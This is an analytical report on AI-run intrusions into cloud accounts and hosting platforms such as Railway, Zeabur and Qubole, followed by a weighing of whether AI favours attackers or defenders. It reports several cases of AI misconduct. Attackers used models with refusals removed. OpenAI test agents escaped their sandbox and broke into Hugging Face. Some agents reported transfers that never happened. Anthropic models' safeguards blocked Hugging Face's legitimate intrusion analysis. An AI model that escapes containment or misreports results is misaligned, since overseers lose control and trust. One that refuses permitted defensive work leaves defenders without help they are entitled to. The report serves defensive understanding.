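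Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*, reports that Truffle Security found more than 9,000 working Amazon keys that were publicly readable on the internet. Some had been exposed since 2022. Such keys were already a risk before AI agents existed, but a person had to spend time finding each one and learning what it opened.

Underhill (2026), in *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, reports that attackers in November 2025 became administrators of a customer's Amazon cloud account in less than ten minutes and took control of 19 identities. They got in with keys that the customer had left in publicly readable storage. Sysdig, the security company that investigated, says they had searched for storage with names typical of AI projects. The keys belonged to a user with permission to read widely across the account, which let the attackers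 survey it in detail. After gaining control, they used the account to run AI models and rent powerful processors, so at least part of what they stole was computing power.

Agents also find weaknesses in places that defenders neglect. The FBI lists supplier portals, mobile app servers, old services left running and applications that departments built for themselves. A portal for a handful of suppliers may have had none of the security reviews that a company's main website usually gets.

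One case involved a previously unknown flaw instead of an old weakness. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* (2026) reports Amazon's finding that agents running on Cairn discovered a zero-day in medical imaging software in 11 minutes. The attackers, whom Amazon links to China, then used it to take full control of university servers. The flaw was a long-familiar type, in which a program lets outsiders reach files beyond the folder meant for them, and specialised research software has probably had less scrutiny than a major cloud product. But no patch existed, so even a university that installed every update immediately would have been exposed.

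That makes it risky to rely on Vehent's finding that the ARTEX campaigns up to October involved no zero-days. Most customers who lose data lose it through keys and permissions they could have corrected, and this will probably stay true for some time. But agents that try everything will sometimes find a previously unknown flaw, particularly in software that few people have examined.

### Fast steps and slow campaigns

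Published times for AI-run attacks range from a fraction of a second to more than two weeks, largely because they measure different things.

| Case | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's case, 2025 | From stolen credentials to administrator access | Under 10 minutes |
| Amazon's Cairn case | Finding a new software flaw | 11 minutes |
| Some ARTEX intrusions, according to the FBI | From first targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours |
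| Google's harvesting case | Collecting thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours |
| Sygnia's case | A whole extortion attack | 72 hours |
| Elastic's case | Use of eight identities in four accounts | 16 days |

Single steps of an intrusion now take minutes, which is too fast for a security team with no one on duty. Whole campaigns still take days. A customer therefore has little hope of manually stopping an AI agent before it moves from its first credential to its second, but has a fair chance of catching it before it finishes if someone is monitoring the account. The victims in these cases often had no one monitoring theirs.

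The headline intrusion times also tend to describe the attackers' best results. The attacker targeting Perplexity worked for two weeks and got nothing there, and reports rarely include the time an agent spends on companies it never breaks into.

### Noisy agents and careless operators

Most of the agents made no effort to hide, and the FBI and the NCSC both regard such attacks as noisy. But investigators can only describe detected attacks, and a quiet agent working slowly with a valid credential could be in many accounts without appearing in any report. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate how noisy AI agents are. Vapor Panda's agents avoided machines with security software, which shows that some operators already care about stealth.

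ARTEX came with its control page open to the internet, and McCarthy and Ramati report that many operators never closed it or changed the default password. The agents look for the same kinds of mistakes in their victims' systems. The security company Censys counted more than 1,400 exposed pages, and the FBI cites over 1,600 in early November. Both figures are far below the 8,427 internet addresses found in another survey, probably in large part because the dates and methods differed.

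Defenders have gained a lot from this carelessness. Check Point calculated costs from data on exposed servers, and Perplexity used records from such servers to warn two other companies. But operators also read security news, and they can close a control page in minutes. If they learn to do so, defenders will lose some of their best evidence about AI-run attacks, even if the number of attacks keeps rising.

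### Which attacks become public

These cases, like the Swiss agency's five attacks, are a poor guide to how often an agent gets in, because few targets publicly report failed attacks. Perplexity is one of the few that did.

The evidence that AI did the work also varies by case. It comes from the agents' own files at Perplexity and from the framework's labels and task numbers in the Wiz campaign. Sygnia stresses the speed and volume of the attacker's activity, but a skilled person with good scripts could produce some of that.

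Sygnia, Elastic, CrowdStrike, Wiz and Google all sell protection against the attacks they describe. On the day it released its November report, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Google product that uses AI to defend against autonomous attacks. Google owns Wiz, which worked with Google's threat analysts on their reports, so agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent companies. The FBI does not sell security products, but its alert draws heavily on research that others had published.

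Commercial interest gives more reason to doubt a report's descriptions than its facts. McCarthy and Ramati describe "explosive growth" in successful attacks during three weeks of November, citing 20 further incidents that companies disclosed and a tripling of requests to Wiz's incident response team. The 20 incidents were related to nine break-ins at AI developer platforms and similar services that Wiz had linked in October. Closer attention could explain part of the increase in known incidents, since Wiz was collecting such cases. It explains less of the increase in requests, because companies seldom call in outside investigators unless they believe somebody has broken in.

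## AI-run intrusions into cloud providers and connected services

A customer that cancels its old keys and requires a second factor for every login can still lose data if an intruder breaks into another company that holds the data or the keys to it. A stolen password usually opens one customer's account, while a breach at a provider can expose thousands of customers at once, including many that made no mistake.

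In the platform breaches of autumn 2026, the intruders mainly wanted environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. Developers store database passwords and keys to outside services there to keep them out of the program's code. A company that runs other people's programs often has to store those programs' variables. An intruder who can read them gets credentials for many customers' databases and AI accounts without attacking the customers themselves.

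### Companies that hold many customers' keys

Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres and divide the machines in them among their customers. Small hosting and developer platforms often rent machines from a large provider and make them easier to use. The platform builds a developer's code into a working program and runs it. Other outside companies, such as the maker of the Drift chat tool, have standing access to their customers' accounts but don't run their software. Standing access means a token or role that lets the company enter an account at any time.

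A breach can spread from one of these companies to the next. Trend Micro, a security company, describes an intrusion at Vercel, a widely used hosting platform. The attackers first compromised an app made by Context.ai that was connected to Vercel's Google accounts. They then used the app to get into Vercel's internal systems, which exposed the variables of some customers who may never have heard of Context.ai. The intrusion began around June 2024, and Vercel disclosed it in April 2026.

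### The October 2026 series

Read and McCarthy counted nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed intrusions in October 2026. The table combines their list with Railway's own report. A dash means that neither source includes that information.

| Platform | Date in October | Cause the company gave | Sign of AI in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 | Stolen credentials | "Agent swarm" |
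| Andromeda | 9 | – | – |
| Zeabur | 14 | Stolen credentials | – |
| Lightning AI | 15 | Stolen credentials | – |
| OpenCode | 16–17 | An old system | "Agent swarm" |
| Railway | 20 | Flaw in its build system | Framework similar to ARTEX |
| Warp | 23 | An outside supplier | "Agent swarm" |
| CommandCode | 28 | – | – |
| Northflank | 30 | – | – |

Within days, more intrusions were disclosed, including at Trigger.dev, Chainstack and Brev, a platform owned by Nvidia. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) adds WorkOS. By 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati put the number of further related incidents at twenty, for a total of about 29 in less than two months.

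The attacks are loosely related by their target. Every public report describes intruders looking for stored variables, especially those that give access to AI models. Wiz found no single flaw or supplier behind the first nine attacks. One group could have carried out several of them, but separate groups would also choose such targets while brokers are buying stolen model access.

The evidence that AI was used is uneven too. Most of the nine companies had published few technical details by the end of October. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp each reported signs of an "agent swarm", but the evidence for this is their own statements, and it isn't clear how much of the work the agents did. For five of the others, including Zeabur, AI use is only suspected, based on the timing and the similar targets.

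### Railway

In *Incident Report*, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) give an hour-by-hour account of the attack on Railway, a hosting platform. Railway built several customers' programs on the same virtual machine and relied on software to keep the builds apart. At 06:50 UTC on 20 October, the attacker began probing the build machines. Thirty-eight minutes later, they used a previously unknown flaw to read files outside their own build. In those files they found a credential that the build servers used to log in to Railway's internal systems.

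The credential should have allowed only build work. But the system that scheduled builds treated anyone holding it as a trusted user, so the attacker could read records of other builds, some of which contained customers' variables. The attacker also copied Railway's source code. According to Cooper and colleagues, this let the attacker move quickly between systems and use many agents to search for further flaws.

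An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, six and a half hours after the first exploit. Railway stopped all builds, fixed the flaw and replaced the credential by 17:28. It then reopened builds, believing it had contained the attack and unaware that the attacker had the source code. The attacker found a second way in. Railway stopped builds again the next morning and removed the attacker at 09:24, about 26 hours after the first exploit. By then, the attacker had obtained and decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway had encrypted the variables, but the attacker could use its systems to decrypt them.

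Few victims respond as quickly as Railway did, but its customers still had little chance to protect themselves. *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) advised all of them to replace their stored secrets, but it appeared almost 31 hours after the alert. By comparison, in the stolen-key case that Wiz investigated, the thieves began testing keys within half an hour.

Having many customers' keys in one place also helped the response. Railway asked AI companies to cancel all the keys it stored, which protected even customers who hadn't read the notice. If the attacker had instead entered those accounts one by one, many of the owners would have had nobody monitoring them for intrusions.

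Railway described the attack as a "contest of agent speed". It said the attacker used models with their refusals removed and, according to Wiz, a framework similar to ARTEX. Railway's engineers watched the intrusion as it happened, so its account is better evidence of AI use than a suspicion based on timing. But the report does not say whether an agent or a person found the first flaw. The 38 minutes would fit either an agent that found the flaw during the attack or an attacker who already knew about it.

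### Zeabur

Zeabur, a Taiwanese-founded hosting platform, suffered two breaches in seven weeks. In *Zeabur August 2026 security incident*, Lin (2026) traces the first, on 27 August, to a customer's chat application, which had a known type of weakness in its permission checks. The attacker took over the application and found that they could connect through Zeabur's internal network to a store of routing information. The store also held old Zeabur keys with no expiry date and no limits on what they could do, including an administrator's key.

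The attacker used the administrator's key to read the settings of an internal service and found the root key to Zeabur's Amazon account, which allows its holder to do anything in the account. They then took control of a group of shared machines in Tokyo. A clean-up program on those machines had a private connection to Zeabur's main database and permission to read more than it needed. The attacker used that connection to copy customers' variables in bulk, even though the database was not open to the internet.

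Any of several ordinary safeguards would have blocked this route or limited the damage. One customer's weak application endangered the others only because Zeabur had kept powerful keys where that application could reach them. Zeabur was already retiring both the old keys and the shared machines, and had announced the end of the shared machines in February. Its monitoring raised no alarm. The company learned of the intrusion from a report of key abuse 24 hours after the attacker's first recorded request, and its first notice to customers understated the damage.

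Lin does not mention any use of AI by the attacker. Some steps were fast, such as using one Amazon key 47 seconds after reading it, but an ordinary script or a well-prepared person could match that.

On 4 September, Zeabur told customers in *Unauthorized Access to Project Environment Variable Data* (2026) that the affected systems were secure and that it had replaced the relevant internal credentials. Less than six weeks later, there was a second intrusion. 李 (2026), in *91APP、Zeabur為何接連遭駭*, reports that the attacker used Amazon keys and management tokens that Zeabur had stored as readable text in a private code repository and had not replaced after August. One key still worked four months after Zeabur had shut down the service it belonged to. The second intrusion lasted more than 16 hours without an alarm, and the attacker read about 3.22 million variables. The breach exposed 321,810 accounts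 (Lojo, *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts*, 2026).

Other claims about the theft are harder to check. After the August breach, 三立新聞網's *Zeabur資安風暴延燒！暗網驚見612GB「完整資料」打包開賣* (2026) reported that someone was offering for sale 612 gigabytes of what they called Zeabur's complete data. The founder replied that the attacker had mainly targeted variables and that he had no evidence of a wholesale leak of customer data. Sellers of stolen data have a reason to exaggerate, but Zeabur had already misjudged the extent of the breach once.

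On 17 October the founder announced that Zeabur would close. Wiz attributes the closure to the breach, but 孫 (2026) reports in *Zeabur宣布將停止營運 消保官：退費原則應以原支付貨幣返還* that the founder also cited the burden of maintenance and slowing growth, since AI had made it easier for developers to deploy programs themselves. The breaches were probably decisive for a business that was already struggling. All services end by 31 December, some earlier in the month, so every remaining customer has to move its programs and data, whether or not the intruder read its variables.

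### Stolen data and stolen model access

Railway believes that its attacker wanted to obtain and sell keys to AI models. eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026) reports that the company put the resulting charges at $740,000 and that some customers will get refunds. That is about $7 for each of 100,000 workspaces, although the charges must have fallen on far fewer customers. Read and McCarthy also mention an unconfirmed social media claim that thieves used keys stored at Railway to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency.

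Because of these sums, a platform attracts more determined attackers than most of its customers would. Suppose thieves earn a tenth of the $740,000, or $74,000, by reselling access, and an attack has a 1% chance of success. By the break-even rule, an attempt is worthwhile if it costs less than $740. For the small company in the earlier example, the limit was $100.

Copying the variables is a data breach even if the attackers only want model access, because the variables are private and many contain passwords to the databases that hold customers' other data. The Railway and Zeabur attackers could have used or sold those passwords. The published losses so far are mostly AI charges, which appear on a bill within days, while the owner of a copied database may not find out for months.

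An attack on 91APP, a Taiwanese company that runs online shops for other brands, exposed customer records more directly. 李 reports that 91APP found traces of ARTEX in its systems after an intrusion on 3 October. The attacker entered through an internal tool that the company had not updated, took a database key from its code store and used it to access shoppers' orders. Criminals then sent fraudulent messages to customers of several brands. The brands were not at fault, but 91APP did not warn them until 15 October, 11 days after a client first alerted it to a problem. The traces are firmer evidence of an AI-assisted data theft than any of the "agent swarm" statements because the company found them on its own systems.

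### Outside companies with standing access

Qubole processes data inside its customers' own Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. Each customer grants access by creating a role that accepts requests from Qubole's account. When Qubole needs access, it asks AWS for temporary credentials to that role and includes an identifying code agreed with the customer. This arrangement follows common advice because it avoids sharing a long-lived key.

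*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how, between 14 and 26 October, an intruder used credentials from Qubole's Amazon account to request access to the roles of many customers. Every request that Wiz attributed to the intruder included the correct code and succeeded. The resulting temporary credentials expired, but anyone with Qubole's credentials could request new ones.

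Most of the roles were no longer in use. In most of the affected accounts that Wiz examined, the intruder's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account all month. These customers seem to have stopped using the service without removing its access.

Inside each account, the intruder listed storage and databases, collected passwords and keys, and tested whether they worked. The intruder then downloaded whatever the role gave access to, sometimes an entire store of files in one session. Amazon's standard log recorded the intruder taking on the role and listing the storage, but not reading individual files. A customer that had not turned on the more detailed log might know that someone had entered the account but never learn what they took.

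Morrow and colleagues report no evidence that the intruder used AI. The intruder named sessions in a regular pattern and moved rapidly between customers, which points to automation, but an ordinary script could have done both. The Qubole incident is therefore a confirmed data theft that has not been confirmed as AI-run.

An attack through ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, involved AI. 李 cites Microsoft's finding that the state-linked group Storm-0940 obtained application credentials after unauthorised access to ConnectWise's cloud backup service. The group, which was using ARTEX, tried them on more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts, a figure that covers attempts rather than breaches. Trying credentials against that many organisations would once have taken a team of people considerable time, but the task suits an AI agent well.

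Attackers can also gain access through a test system that nobody considers important. Defang (2026), a deployment service, had given a test application more permissions than it needed. On 12 November an attacker used that application to publish a false software release, which Defang's production system accepted and ran. The attacker copied the company's operating credentials and main database in about four and a half hours. Some of the credentials also gave access to customers' code repositories and cloud accounts. Defang confirmed the theft 11 days later.

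A supplier's software can expose its customers' keys even if the supplier holds none of them. On 21 October attackers used developers' stolen tokens to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI models. The malicious version was available for about two hours, and Wiz estimates that it was downloaded 49,000 times. Each download could have sent the attackers credentials from the machine that installed it. The number of victims is probably much smaller than the number of downloads, because many downloads are automatic and some machines download more than once.

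### The walls between customers

In all these cases except Railway's, the attacker used credentials or permissions that the victim could have restricted. A more serious concern is that an attacker might break through the software that separates customers on shared machines.

Cloud providers separate customers in several layers. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical machine into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Containers use fewer computing resources because several customers' programs share one operating system, whose core, the kernel, keeps them apart. The provider's management software also has to check that each customer's commands affect only that customer's machines and data.

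If one of these layers failed, somebody with an ordinary account at the provider could reach other customers' data without stealing a password. The victims' settings would make little difference, and their logs might contain no trace of the attack, because the attacker would be working below their systems. An escape through the hypervisor would at first expose only the customers on the same physical machine. An attacker targeting a particular company would have to get onto the machine that held its data, while one looking for any data to sell could take whatever was there.

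Several cases from 2026, all at smaller organisations, involved failures of this kind or a risk of one. Railway's attacker escaped from one customer's build into files on a virtual machine that several customers shared. The barrier around a build is usually weaker than the one between virtual machines, and nothing in Railway's account suggests that the attacker broke through a hypervisor. Phala, a small cloud provider, reports in its *Post-Mortem* (2026) that a mistake in its management software let an attacker change other customers' machines on 1 June. Phala later reversed the changes.

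Kernel flaws threaten everyone who shares an operating system. On 30 April 2026, Pennsylvania State University discovered that its shared research computers were vulnerable to a kernel flaw called Copy Fail. The university immediately restarted the machines, which ended every running job, according to Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026). A commercial provider faces the same choice between interrupting its customers and leaving them exposed, unless it can move their programs to repaired machines first.

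SANS, a security training organisation, reports that AI models under test at OpenAI in July 2026 escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Neither environment was the core of a major cloud, but the agents found weaknesses that nobody had planted for them.

### The largest providers

The nine platforms on Wiz's October list do not include any of the three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The victims' and investigators' reports also do not describe any of the AI-run intrusions above reaching those companies' core systems. Some of the intruders started with extensive access. Zeabur's August attacker held the root key to an Amazon account, and Qubole's intruder had roles in many Amazon accounts, but both appear to have stayed within what those credentials allowed.

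This is some evidence that the largest providers have strong defenses, but the intruders did not try to break them and may have had no reason to. They could use old credentials to get the keys they wanted from customers' accounts and small platforms. Wiz's list also covers platforms for AI developers, so a breach of a service such as Amazon's storage might not have appeared on it. Wiz belongs to Google, so it is poorly placed to judge Google's security independently.

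Outsiders might not learn of an AI-run breach of a cloud provider for a long time. The 2023 theft of Microsoft customers' email was discovered only because one customer had written its own alert. A careful attacker who used AI to find a flaw in a hypervisor would have good reason to exploit the flaw quietly, especially if they worked for a government.

The largest providers are probably harder to breach than Railway or Zeabur, because they can afford large security teams that work day and night and they usually put separate customers in separate virtual machines. But large companies still make ordinary mistakes. Microsoft's 2023 failure began with a key it should have retired, much as Zeabur's began with old keys it had not finished removing. Brev, which is owned by Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies, also had unauthorised activity in its systems from 4 to 20 October.

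One such mistake at Amazon could have had wide effects. CyberDudeBivash (2026), a security company's marketing blog and so not an ideal source, summarises a flaw that Wiz's researchers found in August 2025 and named CodeBreach. A badly written filter could have let outsiders start builds in one of Amazon's systems, steal a token and take over the code of a toolkit that programmers use to connect to Amazon's services. The blog estimates that about two thirds of cloud environments use the toolkit. Amazon fixed the flaw within 48 hours, and nobody is known to have exploited it. Zeabur, by contrast, left exposed keys working for weeks after its first breach.

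A cloud provider that is less likely to be breached may still carry a larger total risk if it has more customers. Suppose a major provider is 100 times less likely than a small platform to suffer a breach that exposes all its customers, but has 1,000 times as many customers. Each customer is 100 times less likely to be exposed with the major provider, but the average number of its customers exposed per year is ten times higher, and a single breach would expose all of its customers at once.

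## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

An AI agent that can find a company's forgotten access key for a thief can also find it for the company. AISI, for instance, used frontier models to find weaknesses in its own cloud platform. Data has not necessarily become easier to steal just because attacks are cheaper, since protecting it may be getting cheaper too.

### The balance and the number of attacks

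The offence–defence balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. Scholars of war first used the idea to ask how easily one state could seize another's territory. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a typical definition, in which the balance is 3 to 1 if a state must invest $3 million in its forces to defeat a neighbour that has invested $1 million. An old rule of thumb is that attackers on land need about three times the defenders' strength. Scholars have argued for decades about whether attackers have the advantage in computer security, and many think they do.

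AI can increase the number of attacks without changing the balance between attackers and defenders. In the small-company example, attackers spent $400 per attempt and an average of $20,000 per successful theft. Suppose preventing one theft would cost the company $40,000. If AI cuts both costs to a twentieth, a theft costs the attacker $1,000 and preventing it costs the company $2,000. Prevention still costs twice as much as theft, but attackers now have a reason to target every similar company whose data is worth more than $1,000 to them. A company is better off than before if it buys the cheaper protection, but much worse off if it buys none.

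Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the question of which side AI will help is too broad to have one answer. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that defenders worldwide currently spend far more than attackers, so a fall in all costs would save defenders more money, but attackers could put their savings into more attacks.

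The balance between attackers and defenders is also hard to measure. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differ by a factor of a million. The balance also depends on what the attacker wants. Backups and manual procedures can keep a hospital running after an attack, and Lohn counts this resilience among the defenders' advantages, but it does little against data theft because a backup doesn't make stolen records private again. The balance is also different for a spy who needs one ministry's files than for a thief who will take any company's customer list.

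### The case for attackers

The oldest argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. If a hypothetical company has 50 possible entry points and each is secure 99% of the time, the chance that at least one is open is about 40%. A human attacker might never find the open one, but an AI agent that tries them all probably will.

An intruder who has got in may still be caught before reaching the data. If reaching it takes ten more steps, each with a 10% chance of causing an alarm that somebody acts on, the intruder completes all ten unnoticed only 35% of the time. Security specialists use the term "defence in depth" for layered protection in which any layer may fail but an intruder has to pass every one. Lohn gives the example of an attacker who must get past the firewall, then the antivirus software, then the tools that look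 for unusual activity.

This reply is weaker for cloud accounts than for office networks. A thief with a powerful stolen credential may need only two steps, listing the storage and copying it. At the same rate of detection, the thief would complete both unnoticed 81% of the time. An AI agent's speed weakens the reply further. If moving faster cuts the chance of a timely response from 10% to 3% per step, even the ten-step intrusion succeeds 74% of the time.

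Lohn's view seems to have shifted. In May 2025 he wrote that layered defences looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. That December, after Anthropic had disclosed the campaign against about 30 organisations, he published an article warning that layered defences could break down against attackers who adapt and work at scale (summarised in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*, 2025). The attack on Perplexity is some evidence for his earlier view, because the agent kept changing its approach and still did not get past the checks on what each account could open.

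In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, made two newer arguments about why attackers can hand more work to AI agents than defenders can. Martin reports that Chismon began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

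Chismon argues that attacks have a clear test of success. Code that exploits a flaw either works or fails, and malware on a victim's machine either contacts its operator or does not. An agent can try something, read the result and try again without asking anyone. Defensive work often has no such test. If a night passes without an alarm, either nobody broke in or the monitoring missed a break-in, and an agent looking at the logs may be unable to tell which.

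Chismon's point applies more to monitoring than to repair. An agent that fixes a software flaw can rerun the original exploit to check that it no longer works, then run the program's ordinary tests to check that nothing else has broken. An agent can also check definitively whether a storage folder is open to the public. Attackers can't always tell whether their agents have succeeded. Some ARTEX agents reported cryptocurrency transfers that never happened, and an agent that cannot find the data it was sent for might invent a plausible substitute.

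Chismon also argues that a botched defensive action harms the system it was supposed to protect. A failed attack usually wastes a little of the attacker's time, but a patch that takes down the VPN keeps staff from working, and a bad firewall rule can stop a company from taking orders. If an agent gets one action in a hundred wrong, an attacker who uses it for 1,000 actions loses ten attempts, while a defender who uses it to make 1,000 changes to live systems may cause ten outages. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He wrote that some board members would see little difference between a defensive mistake that brings down a company's systems and an attack that does the same, though they can't reprimand the attacker.

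This seems the most important of the three arguments, because it explains why defenders may stay slow even when they have equally good models. If an intruder's agent needs ten minutes to become an administrator and the defender's agent has to wait an hour for somebody's approval, the defender's agent can't stop the intruder in time, even if it notices the intrusion immediately. Lohn had made a similar point the year before, arguing that attackers can tolerate errors but need new ideas, whereas defenders have to do many simple tasks without mistakes. AI developers mostly compete on new abilities, so he wants funders and test designers to reward reliability more.

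Defenders can still reduce the problem by choosing which actions to automate. The NCSC suggests judging an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By that standard, an agent could reasonably suspend a single suspicious login for an hour, because a mistake would at worst annoy one employee. Deleting a machine or rewriting a whole account's permissions would be harder to justify. Chismon recommends starting with even lower-risk work, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts. He considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem and advises organisations not to wait for it.

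### The case for defenders

Defenders can know more about their own systems than attackers do. A software company has the source code of its products and can have AI search all of it for flaws. Lohn points out that a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software, while an intruder would risk discovery by scanning it on the victim's machine or copying it elsewhere to scan. Defenders can also run the largest models on powerful machines next to the data, whereas an intruder's agent often has to work through a low-bandwidth connection to stay hidden.

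A cloud customer doesn't have the provider's source code, but it can list its own users, roles, keys and settings, which an intruder has to discover one at a time. The customer may not make that list, though. Rob Joyce, who once led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said that his staff took the time to learn what was actually running on a network, while its owners knew only what they had intended to run. Zeabur's forgotten keys fit his description. Defenders also lose the advantage of having the source code when it is public or when an intruder steals it, as happened at Railway.

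A company can search a new program for flaws and fix them before releasing it. Attackers can also search for flaws in private if they can download the program and run it themselves. If it runs only on the provider's machines, they have to practise on the live service, where the provider can watch them. Defenders of hosted applications therefore have an advantage that defenders of software on a customer's own servers usually lack.

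Another advantage for defenders is that they can change their own systems. They decide which machines can talk to each other, how many passwords somebody may try and how quickly an account can export data. An intruder who returns to a compromised machine may find that they can no longer reach others from it. Lohn stresses delays in particular, because they take away the speed that makes an AI agent dangerous. If copying a whole database requires a colleague's approval, an agent that reached the database in four minutes still has to wait for it. Honest employees have to wait as well, which is one reason companies leave such controls off.

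Finally, a fix protects everyone who installs it. Once a single defender recognises a new exploit, the software maker can issue a patch to all its customers and security companies can update their products to detect the attack. Attackers share tools too, but defenders can download and study them, as they did with ARTEX. The defenders' advantage is greatest where one provider can install the fix for everybody, and smallest where thousands of customers have each made the same mistake in their own settings, since nobody else can be sure which settings are deliberate.

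Maschmeyer (2026) argues in *Deception and Detection* that AI models are by nature better suited to defence, because they are good at recognising patterns, as defenders must, but bad at the creativity and deception that attackers need. His example, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents carried out about 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face noticed them with the help of its own AI agents.

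The example supports him only in part. Hugging Face did detect the agents, but only after they had entered its network, and a thief could have copied a lot of data by then. The case also shows that safeguards on AI models can put defenders at a disadvantage. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, apparently because it looked like hacking, and Hugging Face had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

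Maschmeyer's argument is stronger for espionage, where an agent that is too conspicuous may lose access to the one network its operator cares about. Irregular's tests partly support him, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evading detection than the model before it. But detection matters much less to a criminal who is attacking 200 companies and needs only a few of them to miss the attack. Maschmeyer accepts that small and medium-sized businesses are probably the most attractive targets, and that the largest organisations will gain the most from AI because they have the most data to train defensive models on.

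### A contest between AI agents

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compares equally capable agents at attack and defence in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security weaknesses. Each team ran two agents at once, one to repair its own machine and one to break into the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

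The defending agents had an administrator's password for their machine, while the attacking agents knew only the address of their target. The website regularly checked whether each machine's services were still running and took points away if they weren't. Each match had two teams, so there were 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

| What counts as success | Teams | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
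| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and all services stayed up | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender fixed a flaw, services stayed up and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks much easier than attack if fixing one flaw is enough: it succeeded 54.3% of the time, against 28.3% for attack. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. But 14 of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw failed to keep their services fully available, so defence succeeded about as often as attack when the services also had to stay up. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

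That is direct evidence for Chismon's argument about botched defensive actions. The way teams won also supports the argument. Twelve matches were draws, and only three of the 11 victories came from capturing the hidden text that proves a successful break-in. The other eight went to the team that kept its own services running better.

However, "about as often" is an imprecise result. With so few matches, the data would fit a true advantage of 14 percentage points for defenders or 22 for attackers. The measures also aren't opposites. A defender who fixes one flaw may leave three others open, and a team could achieve the strictest kind of success only because its opponent never found anything. The experiment didn't vary how much either side spent, so it doesn't measure the balance as Garfinkel and Dafoe define it.

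The test conditions differed from a real intrusion in ways that helped each side. Fifteen minutes is very little time for an attack with many steps, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. The defenders knew that their machine had flaws and was under attack, which few companies know, but they had to find and repair everything in those same 15 minutes, with no chance to prepare. People sometimes had to step in when the agents got stuck. Some of the researchers, including Mayoral-Vilches, work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the test, and the paper urges defenders to adopt software of that kind.

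The biggest limitation of these matches is their age. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened practice network in all 12 of its runs, far more than the attacking agents managed in these matches. By then the NCSC was describing a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability. Newer models may also be much better at repairing a machine without breaking it, so a rerun could favour either side. The method's main lesson probably still holds, which is that a test of defensive AI is misleading unless it penalises the damage the defender does.

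### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

AI could help attackers and defenders equally and still change who wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe reached this conclusion by asking what happens when both sides invest more. They compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because an invader can walk around it, so the second half adds far more protection than the first.

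For software, imagine a product with 100 flaws that nobody has found yet. Attackers find each flaw with chance *a*, and defenders find and fix it first with chance *d*. A flaw is useful to attackers only if they find it and the defenders don't, so the expected number of usable flaws is

usable flaws = 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*)

If better AI raises both chances together, the result rises and then falls. The third column of the table assumes that the fixes reach only 80% of the systems running the product, so the formula becomes 100 × *a* × (1 − 0.8*d*).

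| Chance of finding each flaw, both sides | Usable flaws | Usable flaws if fixes reach 80% of systems | Flaws an attacker must find to get one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 100 |

When each side finds 10% of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly everything they discover. At 50%, attackers find five times as many flaws as at 10%, and defenders have removed only half of those. At 99%, defenders have found almost every flaw, so nearly all of the attackers' discoveries are useless.

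The last column shows how this affects the offence–defence balance. At 50%, the defenders have made 50 discoveries, and an attacker needs only two to get one usable flaw, a ratio of 25 to 1 in the attacker's favour. At 99%, the defenders have made 99 discoveries and the attacker needs 100, so the ratio is about even. The balance has moved because the number of flaws is limited and the defenders have found nearly all of them, even though neither side has become more skilful relative to the other.

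The third column is much less encouraging. Its figure of 21 is an average over very different systems. Those that received the fixes have about one usable flaw each, while the remaining fifth have all 99 flaws that the attackers found. These slow adopters would be worse off than at the start. Further progress in finding flaws cannot bring the average below 20 while a fifth of systems go without fixes. To bring the average back down to 9 at the 99% level, fixes would have to reach about 92% of systems.

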